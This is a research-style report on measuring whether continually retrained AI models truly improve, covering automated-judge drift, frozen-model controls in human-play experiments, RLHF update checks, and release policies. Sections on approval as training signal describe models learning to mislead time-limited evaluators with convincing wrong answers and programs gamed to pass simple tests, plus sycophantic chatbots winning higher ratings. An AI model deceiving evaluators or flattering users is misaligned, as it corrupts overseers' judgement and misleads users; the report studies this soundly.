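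Human inconsistency limits the saving, however good the judge becomes. If evaluators depart from their settled verdict 15% of the time, even a judge that always gave the settled verdict would disagree with them on 15% of answers. If half the answers are acceptable, using that judge would be worth slightly less than doubling the number of human checks. The method is also of little use against a rare fault that the judge cannot detect. A fault in one answer in 200 will turn up about twice in 400 human checks, and the judge's 10,000 verdicts will add no information about it.

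Li's own monitor uses the same correction with two automated judges. The cheap one scores every item, and the strong one scores a sample. In simulations, the monitor detected a decline confined to one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the strong judge on every item. A version that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline of this kind at any of the three sampling rates tested. A company with a small human panel should therefore decide in advance which topics matter enough to sample separately.

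### When the automated judge changes

The correction is valid only for the judge it was measured on. Suppose an update makes the judge more lenient, and it now accepts 86% of the same answers. A company that still subtracts last quarter's six points will report 80%, an improvement that did not happen. If people and the new judge both score a fresh sample, the measured gap widens to about 10 points and the estimate returns to 76%. Each round therefore needs a human-scored sample, although that sample can shrink.

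Recent tests suggest that such changes are common and hard to predict. Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma seemed stricter, but the evidence was weak. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. If a pipeline had used it to select the top 30%, 59% of the selection would have changed. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and this problem did not occur with the same model on code reviews.

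Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if the new judge's scores have shifted uniformly, scoring everything again if their order has changed, and not using the new judge if it can no longer tell answers apart. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to identify which change has occurred. Prediction-powered estimation offers some protection in the last case, because if a judge gives every answer the same score, its scores cancel out of the formula and leave the plain human average. The company then loses the saving, but the judge does not distort the result.

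*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to LLM judges that mark essays. All five changed how severely the judges marked, and the agreement score clearly rose after two updates and clearly fell after two others. The judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in how the service ran them may explain some of these shifts.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports the most dramatic case, which is also the least certain. It studied an AI agent that chooses among eleven styles of answering and favours those that an automated judge prefers, and tested whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. With a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the judge, eight runs in May 2026 gave a strong average carry-over of 1.176. Eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero.

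Liu inferred that OpenAI had silently changed the model, because the protocol and the model's name were the same, but cautions that this is one documented case and doesn't establish a general law. Even the inference is open to doubt, because both sets of runs reached GPT-4o through an intermediary service, where something could have changed or failed. Liu also discarded another GPT-4o result, which was all zeros, as a data artefact. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June, the carry-over was strong again, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change to the model. Still, the reversal shows that a study run only in May, or only in early June, would have led to an overconfident conclusion.

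Liu had no fixed set of human-scored answers, which could have shown whether the judge was marking differently. Li adds such a set, called anchors, to the monitor, and the current judge re-scores it repeatedly. Since the answers and their human scores stay fixed, only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones. If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set period afterwards, Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge. The rule correctly identified a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt set off the main monitor, the rule attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. The anchors have to be re-scored often enough to raise an alarm first, or the company may withdraw a good update.

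How strict a judge looks also depends on the choice of anchors. Zhang and Yang's new Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a set built partly from deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary ones, so a company should draw most of its anchors from normal use. The anchors' human labels also go out of date. A judge that still matches human verdicts from two years ago may be far more lenient than today's users, and the company can only find this out by having people judge the same answers again.

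## Experiments that retrained a model in rounds while people judged it

A frozen model can also show how much of an apparent improvement comes from changes in its users. Researchers at Cornell University used one this way in three experiments published between 2021 and 2024. In each, people played a game with a language model, the researchers retrained the model on those games, and people played with the new version. At the end, the researchers brought back the first version without telling the players, to see whether people had simply become better at working with the model.

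### A model that gives instructions

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) used CerealBar, a computer game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of matching cards in a 3D landscape. The leader sees everything, while the follower sees only what is ahead. In this study, the leader was a program that planned each turn and used a small language model to write instructions for the follower's part. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, played the follower.

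After each instruction, the player answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they had followed all of it and found everything correct, and whether it was grammatical. If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative training example. If both were yes, it became a positive example of how to describe the path the player had taken, even if the program had planned a different one. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

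Over 14 rounds of about 100 games each, the share of instructions that players carried out as planned rose from about 45% to 79%. The game's software could check this from the cards that the player visited, so a change in anyone's standards could not affect the result, though a change in the players' skill could.

In the last round, the researchers assigned each game at random to one of three models. The first model scored 45.1%, compared with 44.8% in round one, so the players had not measurably adapted. The latest model scored 79.4%. The third model, trained only on the original data but for as many steps as the latest model, scored 49.6%. Longer training can thus account for about 4.5 of the 34.3 points between the first and latest models, which leaves about 29.8 for the data from the games.

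As the model was retrained, its vocabulary shrank and its instructions grew shorter, partly because it made fewer mistakes, but it also began to leave out landmarks that players needed. In samples of 100 faulty instructions, 8 lacked necessary detail in the first round and 26 in the last. But faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8% of the total, so underspecified ones rose only from about 5.5% to 7.0% of all instructions. Players may have made up for missing details by exploring, and in those cases the completion rate would not show the fault.

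### Players who learned what to ask

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had a human leader type instructions, watch the model carry them out, and press a button at any moment to signal approval or disapproval. Leaders could also "reboot" the model to stop it from going badly wrong. The researchers matched each button press to a recent action, allowing 0.2 seconds for the leader's reaction, and applied the same signal to earlier actions that had received no feedback. They retrained the model from scratch after every round.

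The buttons supplied the training signal, but the main measure of progress came from separate judgements. Experienced players watched replays of a random sample of instructions and decided whether the model had carried out each one correctly. The researchers counted every rebooted instruction as a failure:

**accuracy = share of completed instructions judged correct × share of instructions not rebooted.**

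Over 11 rounds and 3,368 games, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. But the share of instructions that named several cards, which are harder to carry out, fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. This change in what players asked for is user adaptation, and it belongs to the difficulty term *D* in the equation for an observed score.

To measure its effect, Suhr and Artzi ran 571 more games in which players met either the first model or the last one, at random and without knowing which. The first model now scored 70.4% and the last one 83.6%. The total rise since round one then divides into two parts:

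**83.6 − 66.7 = (83.6 − 70.4) + (70.4 − 66.7)**

**16.9 = 13.2 + 3.7.**

The 13.2 points separate two models that faced the same players in the same period. The other 3.7 points came from a model that had not changed, so Suhr and Artzi attribute them to the players. They make up 22% of the total ("roughly 20%" in the paper). Without the old model for comparison, the researchers would have had only the 15.4-point rise between the first and last rounds, which overstates the new model's advantage by 2.2 points, or about a sixth. The paper's abstract reports the 15.4-point rise.

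The 20% is a rough estimate. With 400 judged instructions in the final test, the 3.7-point rise has a standard error of at least two points, so it could be due to chance. The 13.2-point advantage is much too large to be due to chance. The estimate also assumes that the people judging the replays kept the same standard. If they had become more lenient since round one, the first model's score would have risen even if the players had learned nothing. Asking them to judge some of the old replays again would have tested this.

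The control also detects only the kind of adaptation that helps the old model. After weeks with later versions, players may have learned phrasings that only those versions understood, and any benefit from this would count towards the 13.2 points. To find out, one could give the last model to newcomers:

| | Players in round one | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 66.7% | 70.4% |
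| Last model | not tested | 83.6% |

If newcomers scored 80% with the last model, its advantage for them would be 13.3 points, nearly the same as for experienced players. If they scored 75%, the advantage would be only 8.3 points, and much of the measured advantage would depend on what players had learned. A company that wants to attract new customers needs to know how much of the advantage newcomers would get.

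The players' own opinions improved much more than the judged accuracy. Players agreed that the model had completed all the tasks they gave it after 27.7% of games in the first round and 59.8% in the last. An average game had about 14 instructions, so at 66.7% accuracy, with independent errors, fewer than 1% of games would have been free of mistakes. Many players must have overlooked errors or counted a task as complete once they had corrected the model.

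### Learning from what players say next

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, took feedback from what players said during a game, without using buttons or questions. A player saw ten abstract figures, three to five of them marked as targets, and had ten turns to describe the targets to a model that could select or deselect figures. The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which accepts images and text. After each round, the original version of the model classified the player's reply to each move. "Try again" counted against the move, while going on to the next target counted in its favour. The most successful variant trained only on moves that received a favourable reply.

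Over six rounds of retraining, the share of games that ended with exactly the right figures selected rose from 31.4% to 81.9%. When the researchers brought back the first model in the last round, it scored 33.0%. By the same calculation as before, 48.9 points of the 50.5-point gain came from the model and 1.6 from the players. With about 330 games per round, the 95% interval for the players' contribution runs from roughly −6 to +9 points. The players may therefore have adapted somewhat, but even if they contributed nine points, most of the gain would still come from retraining.

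The players changed how they wrote, using 1,458 different words with the first model at the start and 1,311 at the end, but this evidently did little to help the model understand them. Suhr and Artzi's players also wrote their own messages, so control over wording doesn't explain why adaptation seemed larger in that study. The difference between the studies may be due to chance.

Chen, Gul and colleagues tried six ways of retraining for three rounds and continued only with the best. Its success rate went from 78.7% in round three to 77.1%, 77.3% and finally 81.9%. They describe a plateau followed by renewed improvement, and suspect they had let too few of the model's weights change. Chance could also produce this pattern, since the best of six results tends to be lower the next time and the last rise of 4.6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. Another variant did deteriorate, with its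 success rate falling from 52.0% to 46.9% in the third round, and it had begun to issue meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". A filter removed these commands, but the variant still performed poorly.

### The price of a control

| | Kojima and colleagues | Suhr and Artzi | Chen, Gul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Games | 1,445 | 3,368 | 7,230, over all variants |
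| Cost | $2,895 | $15,944 | $11,180 |
| Cost per game | $2.00 | $4.73 | $1.55 |
| First model at the start | 44.8% | 66.7% | 31.4% |
| First model at the end | 45.1% | 70.4% | 33.0% |
| Last model at the end | 79.4% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

These studies cost little partly because the same games served as both test and training data. Each version played its games before the researchers trained its successor on them, so no version was tested on games it had been trained on. The gains were also large enough to detect in a few hundred games. A company looking for a two-point change between updates would need far more games.

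Suhr and Artzi's figure of $4.73 per game is the total cost divided by the number of games. They also give an average of $2.91 per game across all their experiments and do not explain the difference. Judging the replays, at seven cents each, would have cost less than $1,000, which is too little to account for it. At $4.73 a game, the final test would have added about $2,700, or 17%, to the cost of the main experiment. Chen, Gul and colleagues' control probably cost about $500.

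Another drawback is that some users have to use an inferior model. In another of Suhr and Artzi's experiments, players gave positive ratings to only 2% of their games with a deliberately undertrained model. A company could limit the number of users affected by giving the old version to a small random share of them, or by asking paid evaluators to use it.

The results may not carry over to a general chatbot. The games had narrow rules and, in two of the three studies, a measure of success that software could check. Players earned bonuses for doing well, so they had a reason to cooperate with a poor model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people use a model less after seeing it make errors. The people still using a real product in the last round may therefore be those who had the best experience in the first. The groups were also small, with 108 qualified workers in Suhr and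 Artzi's study and 33 in Chen, Gul and colleagues'.

The researchers also designed the experiments to show improvement on one task, and looked less for declines on others. Chen, Gul and colleagues say that their model's other abilities probably got worse. Redeploying the first model would help check this only if people also gave it tasks outside the game.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta

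*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its chat models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowd workers chatted with the models and chose the better of two answers at every turn. The team used these choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer. They then trained the chat model to score well on the preference model and gave the new version to the workers.

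Anthropic often had several versions in use at once, so a worker could compare two versions' replies to the same message. The team converted the results into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. It also compared later versions with a fixed reference, the model before training on human preferences. In a further experiment, it held the amount of data and the training settings fixed to check whether the weekly updating itself had helped.

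The crowd workers, however, were "not held fixed", and Bai and colleagues thought their quality had probably improved during the project. Early on, about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data, so a few individuals' tastes could have had a large influence. When the gaps between some older models came out smaller than in a previous study, the team attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. But it also suggested that workers' expectations had shifted after they had spent most of their time with better models. Four years later, the analysis of Arena votes measured such a shift.

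Comparing versions directly largely cancels out a general rise in people's standards, but not a growing taste for the newer versions' style. Judges who had never used any of the versions would have helped to test for such a shift in taste.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly published models, describes a larger operation, in which Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. To check for regressions, Meta had both the new version and the previous one answer prompts in the next round of annotation. The check added almost no work because the annotators were already comparing answers. It held the prompt, the annotator and the date constant, but compared only consecutive versions.

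People who read the model's output noticed that RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained each version only on the best answers from the version just before it, so when a skill weakened in one round, the next round had few good examples of it. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

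For its main human evaluation, Meta used a fixed set of more than 4,000 prompts, with three evaluators per comparison and a date-stamped version of ChatGPT as one of the rival models. Evaluators agreed least when two models were close in quality, as successive updates usually are. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and evaluators judged only the last answer of a conversation. People also checked the major versions, but the published curve of progress from version to version came from automated judgments by GPT-4 and by Meta's own reward models, which had also guided the training.

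### Human judges in more recent work

Cost is part of the reason for using automated judges. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe for retraining in rounds that uses a preference model instead of people, because open-source groups with little money usually can't collect fresh human feedback. An earlier project, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), did use people but completed only two rounds, on a single tower-building task. It began with 55,000 episodes of human interaction.

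Companies with many users can go further. The clearest recent example is Meta's character model, which had 15 versions and used paid annotators. Cursor relies mainly on what programmers do with its suggestions. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning, citing Cursor's short training cycles as an example, and calls for validation to continue after deployment.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also uses an unchanged starting point, measuring how often a retrained model beats its own base model at meeting one user's preferences. Another experiment in the paper trains a model over 1,500 interactions, introducing a new preference after every 500, to see whether the model forgets the earlier ones. These experiments test whether a model can follow a particular user's wishes, a narrower question than whether a varied panel finds each version better.

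*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) proposes comparing every update with the frozen first version and a version rebuilt from scratch. The updates change a forecasting model's written guidance rather than its weights, and the scores are automatic. In the one cycle the researchers ran, an update repaired forecasts of search trends but slightly worsened those for commodities and currencies, so they used the new guidance only for search trends and kept the old guidance for the other two.

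## When evaluators' approval is also the training signal

Anthropic and Meta used people's choices between answers both to train their chat models and to measure whether the models had improved. Using the same kind of judgement for both saves money but weakens the measurement, because training moves a model towards whatever people approve, and people sometimes approve answers that only look good.

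### The loop, round by round

In each round, evaluators approve some of the current version's answers and reject others. Training on these verdicts makes answers like the approved ones more likely in the next version. The same evaluators, or similar people, then judge that version and approve more of its answers because it produces more of what they liked.

If every answer is either correct or wrong, the share that evaluators approve is

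**approval = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*,**

where *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* is the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Only *c* measures correctness. Training can also raise approval by presenting correct answers more clearly, which raises *t*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *f*.

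An invented example shows how a gap between approval and correctness can develop. At first, 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. Evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones, and 90% of the convincing errors. Each new version then produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the previous version's approved answers.

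| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approval | Approval minus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 61.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 65.6% | 19.7% | 14.8% | 71.6% | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 75.4% | 3.2% | 21.5% | 80.6% | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 73.2% | 0.4% | 26.4% | 82.4% | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.0% | 39.4% | 83.9% | 23.3 points |

The early rounds mostly remove plain mistakes, so correctness rises along with approval. Once few of those mistakes are left, convincing errors start to replace correct answers, and correctness falls while approval keeps rising. If evaluators approved only 70% of the convincing errors, correctness would rise in every round. The outcome depends on whether evaluators approve the most convincing errors more often than correct answers.

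Under this rule, approval can't fall from one round to the next, even if correctness does. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of improvement, because a company should expect one whether or not correctness improves. A frozen reference does not solve this problem, because the evaluators' standard stays the same while the model learns to exploit weaknesses in that standard. In the equation for an observed score, *Q* is the score that a fixed panel would give, so it includes any error that the whole panel shares.

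### Three minutes to spot a wrong answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap in tasks with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a reward model, such as Anthropic's preference model.

One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. For this task, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other task was to write a program that passed all of a problem's tests, with 34 tests per problem on average. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

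They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
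|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points in the setup where approval rose by 9.4. After the task-specific training, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

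The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Carelessness does not explain the results, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less.

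### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of this work and examined its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that the training made misleading answers almost inevitable. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score arguments only on how they sounded. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter to about 98% of questions.

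The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the reward model and the answering model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original decline.

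The critics retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software had cut short about a third of the prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues, whose reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, say that other developers also shorten texts. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people short of time can't check a long article either. However, their paper presented the setup as ordinary practice and did not mention these limits.

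The measurements of the human evaluators remain valid despite this critique. People who had the full passage approved many more wrong answers after the training. But the critique makes the experiment poor evidence of how often a well-built training process would have this effect. The experiment also covered a single round, so it does not show the gap widening over successive updates.

The critics accept the general risk. They say that training on feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in released products, though the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is one example. Continual retraining usually relies on user feedback, so such cases are more relevant to it than the laboratory result.

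### Flattery earns good ratings

Many requests, such as those for advice about a quarrel, have no correct answer to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

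Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But its replies made them more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair". The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval.

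In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When they chose which one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

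Paid annotators can show the same preference. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators in Anthropic's published preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one assistant that differed only in their system prompts. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on general knowledge when nobody pressed them.

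In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.78 points lower for respect than the version with no special instructions. Making the assistant more sycophantic than it already was did not significantly raise its ratings. This suggests some limit to how much approval rewards flattery, but it also means that anyone relying on user ratings might have missed a 51-point loss of accuracy under pressure.

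The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so the participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The prompts changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked only the tone. In that case, a developer could improve the tone without reducing accuracy.

### Four weeks with an unchanged model

All these judgements came after brief use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous, and inclined to claim feelings and show interest in the user. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths and kept it fixed, so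 the changes over time came mainly from the participants.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month.

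Attachment, by contrast, increased. Users of all versions became sadder over time when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Users of those versions also became more interested in future AI companionship. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking behaviour had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

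Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences collected in single sessions, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later. The result may not apply to a model that agrees too readily, because warmth is not the same as flattery. But it is another reason not to measure quality by return visits, since people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less.

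### What human feedback gets right

Training on approval can also produce real improvement. In the Cornell games, later versions outperformed a redeployed first model, in two cases on measures that software could check. Chandna and colleagues' 23-point gain came from a reward model trained on people's general preferences, once that model was given the passage. People also dislike most faults. In the invented example, feedback removed nearly all the plain mistakes within three rounds.

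Repeated rounds can also correct some of the damage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the process, using a "gold-standard" reward model as the truth. The trained model exploited errors in its reward model less with each round, as that reward model came closer to the gold standard. The gains began to level off after about three rounds.

This simulation covers a reward model's failure to imitate people, but not people's failure to recognise a good answer, because its gold standard was right by definition. Fresh human verdicts correct the first kind of error, since people reject answers that only the reward model overrated. They can't correct the second kind when people overrate the same answers.

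### Judgements that never enter training

The simplest safeguard is to divide evaluators into two groups, using one group's judgments for training and the other's for testing. This prevents a model from scoring higher in tests because it has learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it, such as the few who supplied most of Anthropic's early data.

Using different people to train and test a model does not remove weaknesses that both groups share. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had not supplied the judgments used to train either reward model, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the language model was trained. A company needs test evaluators who are better informed than its trainers, as well as different people.

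The separation also fails if the company keeps using the test group to choose what to release. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and the group's average score for each has a standard error of 2 points. The top candidate will score about 3 points above its true average by luck alone, so a new group should re-evaluate it.

Questions with known answers give stronger protection because they let the company calculate *c*, *t* and *f* separately. Wen and colleagues could see the gap only because they had such questions. The check also needs fairly little data. In their programming task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. To detect a rise that large with 80% power, a company needs about 110 wrong answers from each version, assuming independent verdicts.

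The wrong answers used to test evaluators should come from the model itself. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own model, it did little better than chance. Human evaluators may likewise catch the damaged answers that a company plants to test their attention but miss errors that training has made convincing. Known-answer questions must also be kept out of the training data, and they are of little use for evaluating personal advice.

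### Later, slower and narrower questions

When a model gives advice, a company can wait to collect feedback until people have seen what happened. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on ordinary feedback with training on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The model trained on ordinary feedback received higher immediate satisfaction ratings, but the model trained on hindsight feedback produced more actual benefit for users, higher ratings afterwards and less regret. Simulated outcomes are quick and clear, whereas the results of real advice may take months to appear and have several causes.

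Evidence from real conversations is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users rated these conversations above average. Ratings were well below average when the distortion had actually affected users' value judgements or actions, but they stayed above average when it had affected users' beliefs about reality, perhaps because people who have accepted a false belief don't know anything is wrong.

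More time and expert help should reduce errors, but there is little direct evidence. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. Three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers can evidently agree when they have time. Wen and colleagues also note that few studies of AI help for evaluators have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Until such tests exist, a company could have specialists judge a small random sample without a time limit and measure how often they overturn the ordinary panel's judgments.

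Narrower questions may also help. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth raised ratings of engagingness but not of helpfulness. However, asking about a virtue such as fairness is not enough, since Cheng and colleagues' participants thought flattering replies were fair. Questions about something an evaluator can point to in the text are probably safer. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view, and an evaluator can check for this without deciding whether the advice was good. Nobody has yet shown that such questions still work when models are trained on the answers. If a company adds them to the reward, a model can learn to mention the other person in one sentence and flatter the user in the rest, so the company should keep some of the questions only for testing.

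## Deciding whether an update may be released

Companies rarely require every update to beat the previous version. They may accept one that makes the model cheaper to run, faster or harder to misuse, as long as people like the answers about as much as before. That rule is sensible for a single update, but it allows small losses in quality, which can add up over twelve updates and leave users with a much worse model.

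### How small losses add up

Suppose evaluators prefer each new version to its predecessor 48% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of successive comparisons add up. Each step contributes ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.080, so twelve steps come to −0.96, and the twelfth update would win only

**1 / (1 + e^0.96) ≈ 28%**

of its comparisons with the starting version.

| Updates since the starting version | Win rate against it | Decisive comparisons needed to detect the loss |
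|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 4,900 |
| 3 | 44% | about 550 |
| 6 | 38% | about 140 |
| 12 | 28% | about 40 |

As in the earlier example of ten updates, only the comparison with a fixed reference is affordable. Comparing directly with the reference also avoids relying on the Bradley–Terry model, which may be wrong here. If early updates made answers warmer and later ones made them shorter, people could like the twelfth version more or less than the sum of the differences between successive versions predicts.

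If a company blocks an update only when it finds a significant loss, a smaller study makes release more likely. An update that truly wins 48% of decisive comparisons has an 80% chance of passing a study with 784 of them, and a 94% chance with 100. With 100 comparisons per update, the company has nearly an even chance of releasing all twelve such updates in a row.

A noninferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so the company must show that the new version is not worse than its predecessor by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of three percentage points, the whole 90% interval for the win rate must lie above 47%. An update exactly as good as its predecessor would need about 1,700 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing, and with only 100 it would pass about one time in seven. Losses can still add up across updates, because a 48% win rate against the predecessor is within the margin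 every time.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers have met the same problem, which they call bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the current one, and then becomes the standard for the next, treatments can get steadily worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether this could also happen to medical software that its makers keep retraining.

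A simulation study compared policies for approving updates to software that detects a disease. The software's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither score was more than five percentage points below the reference version's and at least one was higher. The policies differed mainly in which earlier versions served as references.

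In one scenario, each proposed update lowered one of two scores by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each proposal was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by a net 1.25 points. In another scenario, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternately got worse and better for ten periods at a time.

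| Policy | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsening | Final sensitivity, proposals rising and falling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing only against the version in use allowed bio-creep in the first scenario. Testing only against the first version prevented bio-creep in that scenario but failed in the other, because once the software had improved, later versions could lose much of the gain and still beat the original.

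The policy in the last row did well in both scenarios, approving no bad updates in 50 runs of each. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. Each proposal's tests use part of this budget, which becomes available again when those tests leave the window. The software tests a proposal against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. Since a proposal must pass every test, testing it against more versions does not increase the risk of a bad approval.

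This caution delays good updates. When every proposal improved both scores by four points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the budgeted policy, 77.1% when testing only against the version in use, and 79.0% when approving everything.

The protection also depends on stable conditions. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, because the versions' relative performance kept changing. The budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, whereas the first version would have scored 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still control errors when the data change over time.

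Users keep bringing new kinds of request to chatbots, so even a company that judges its old versions again in every round can't know which version will handle next year's requests best.

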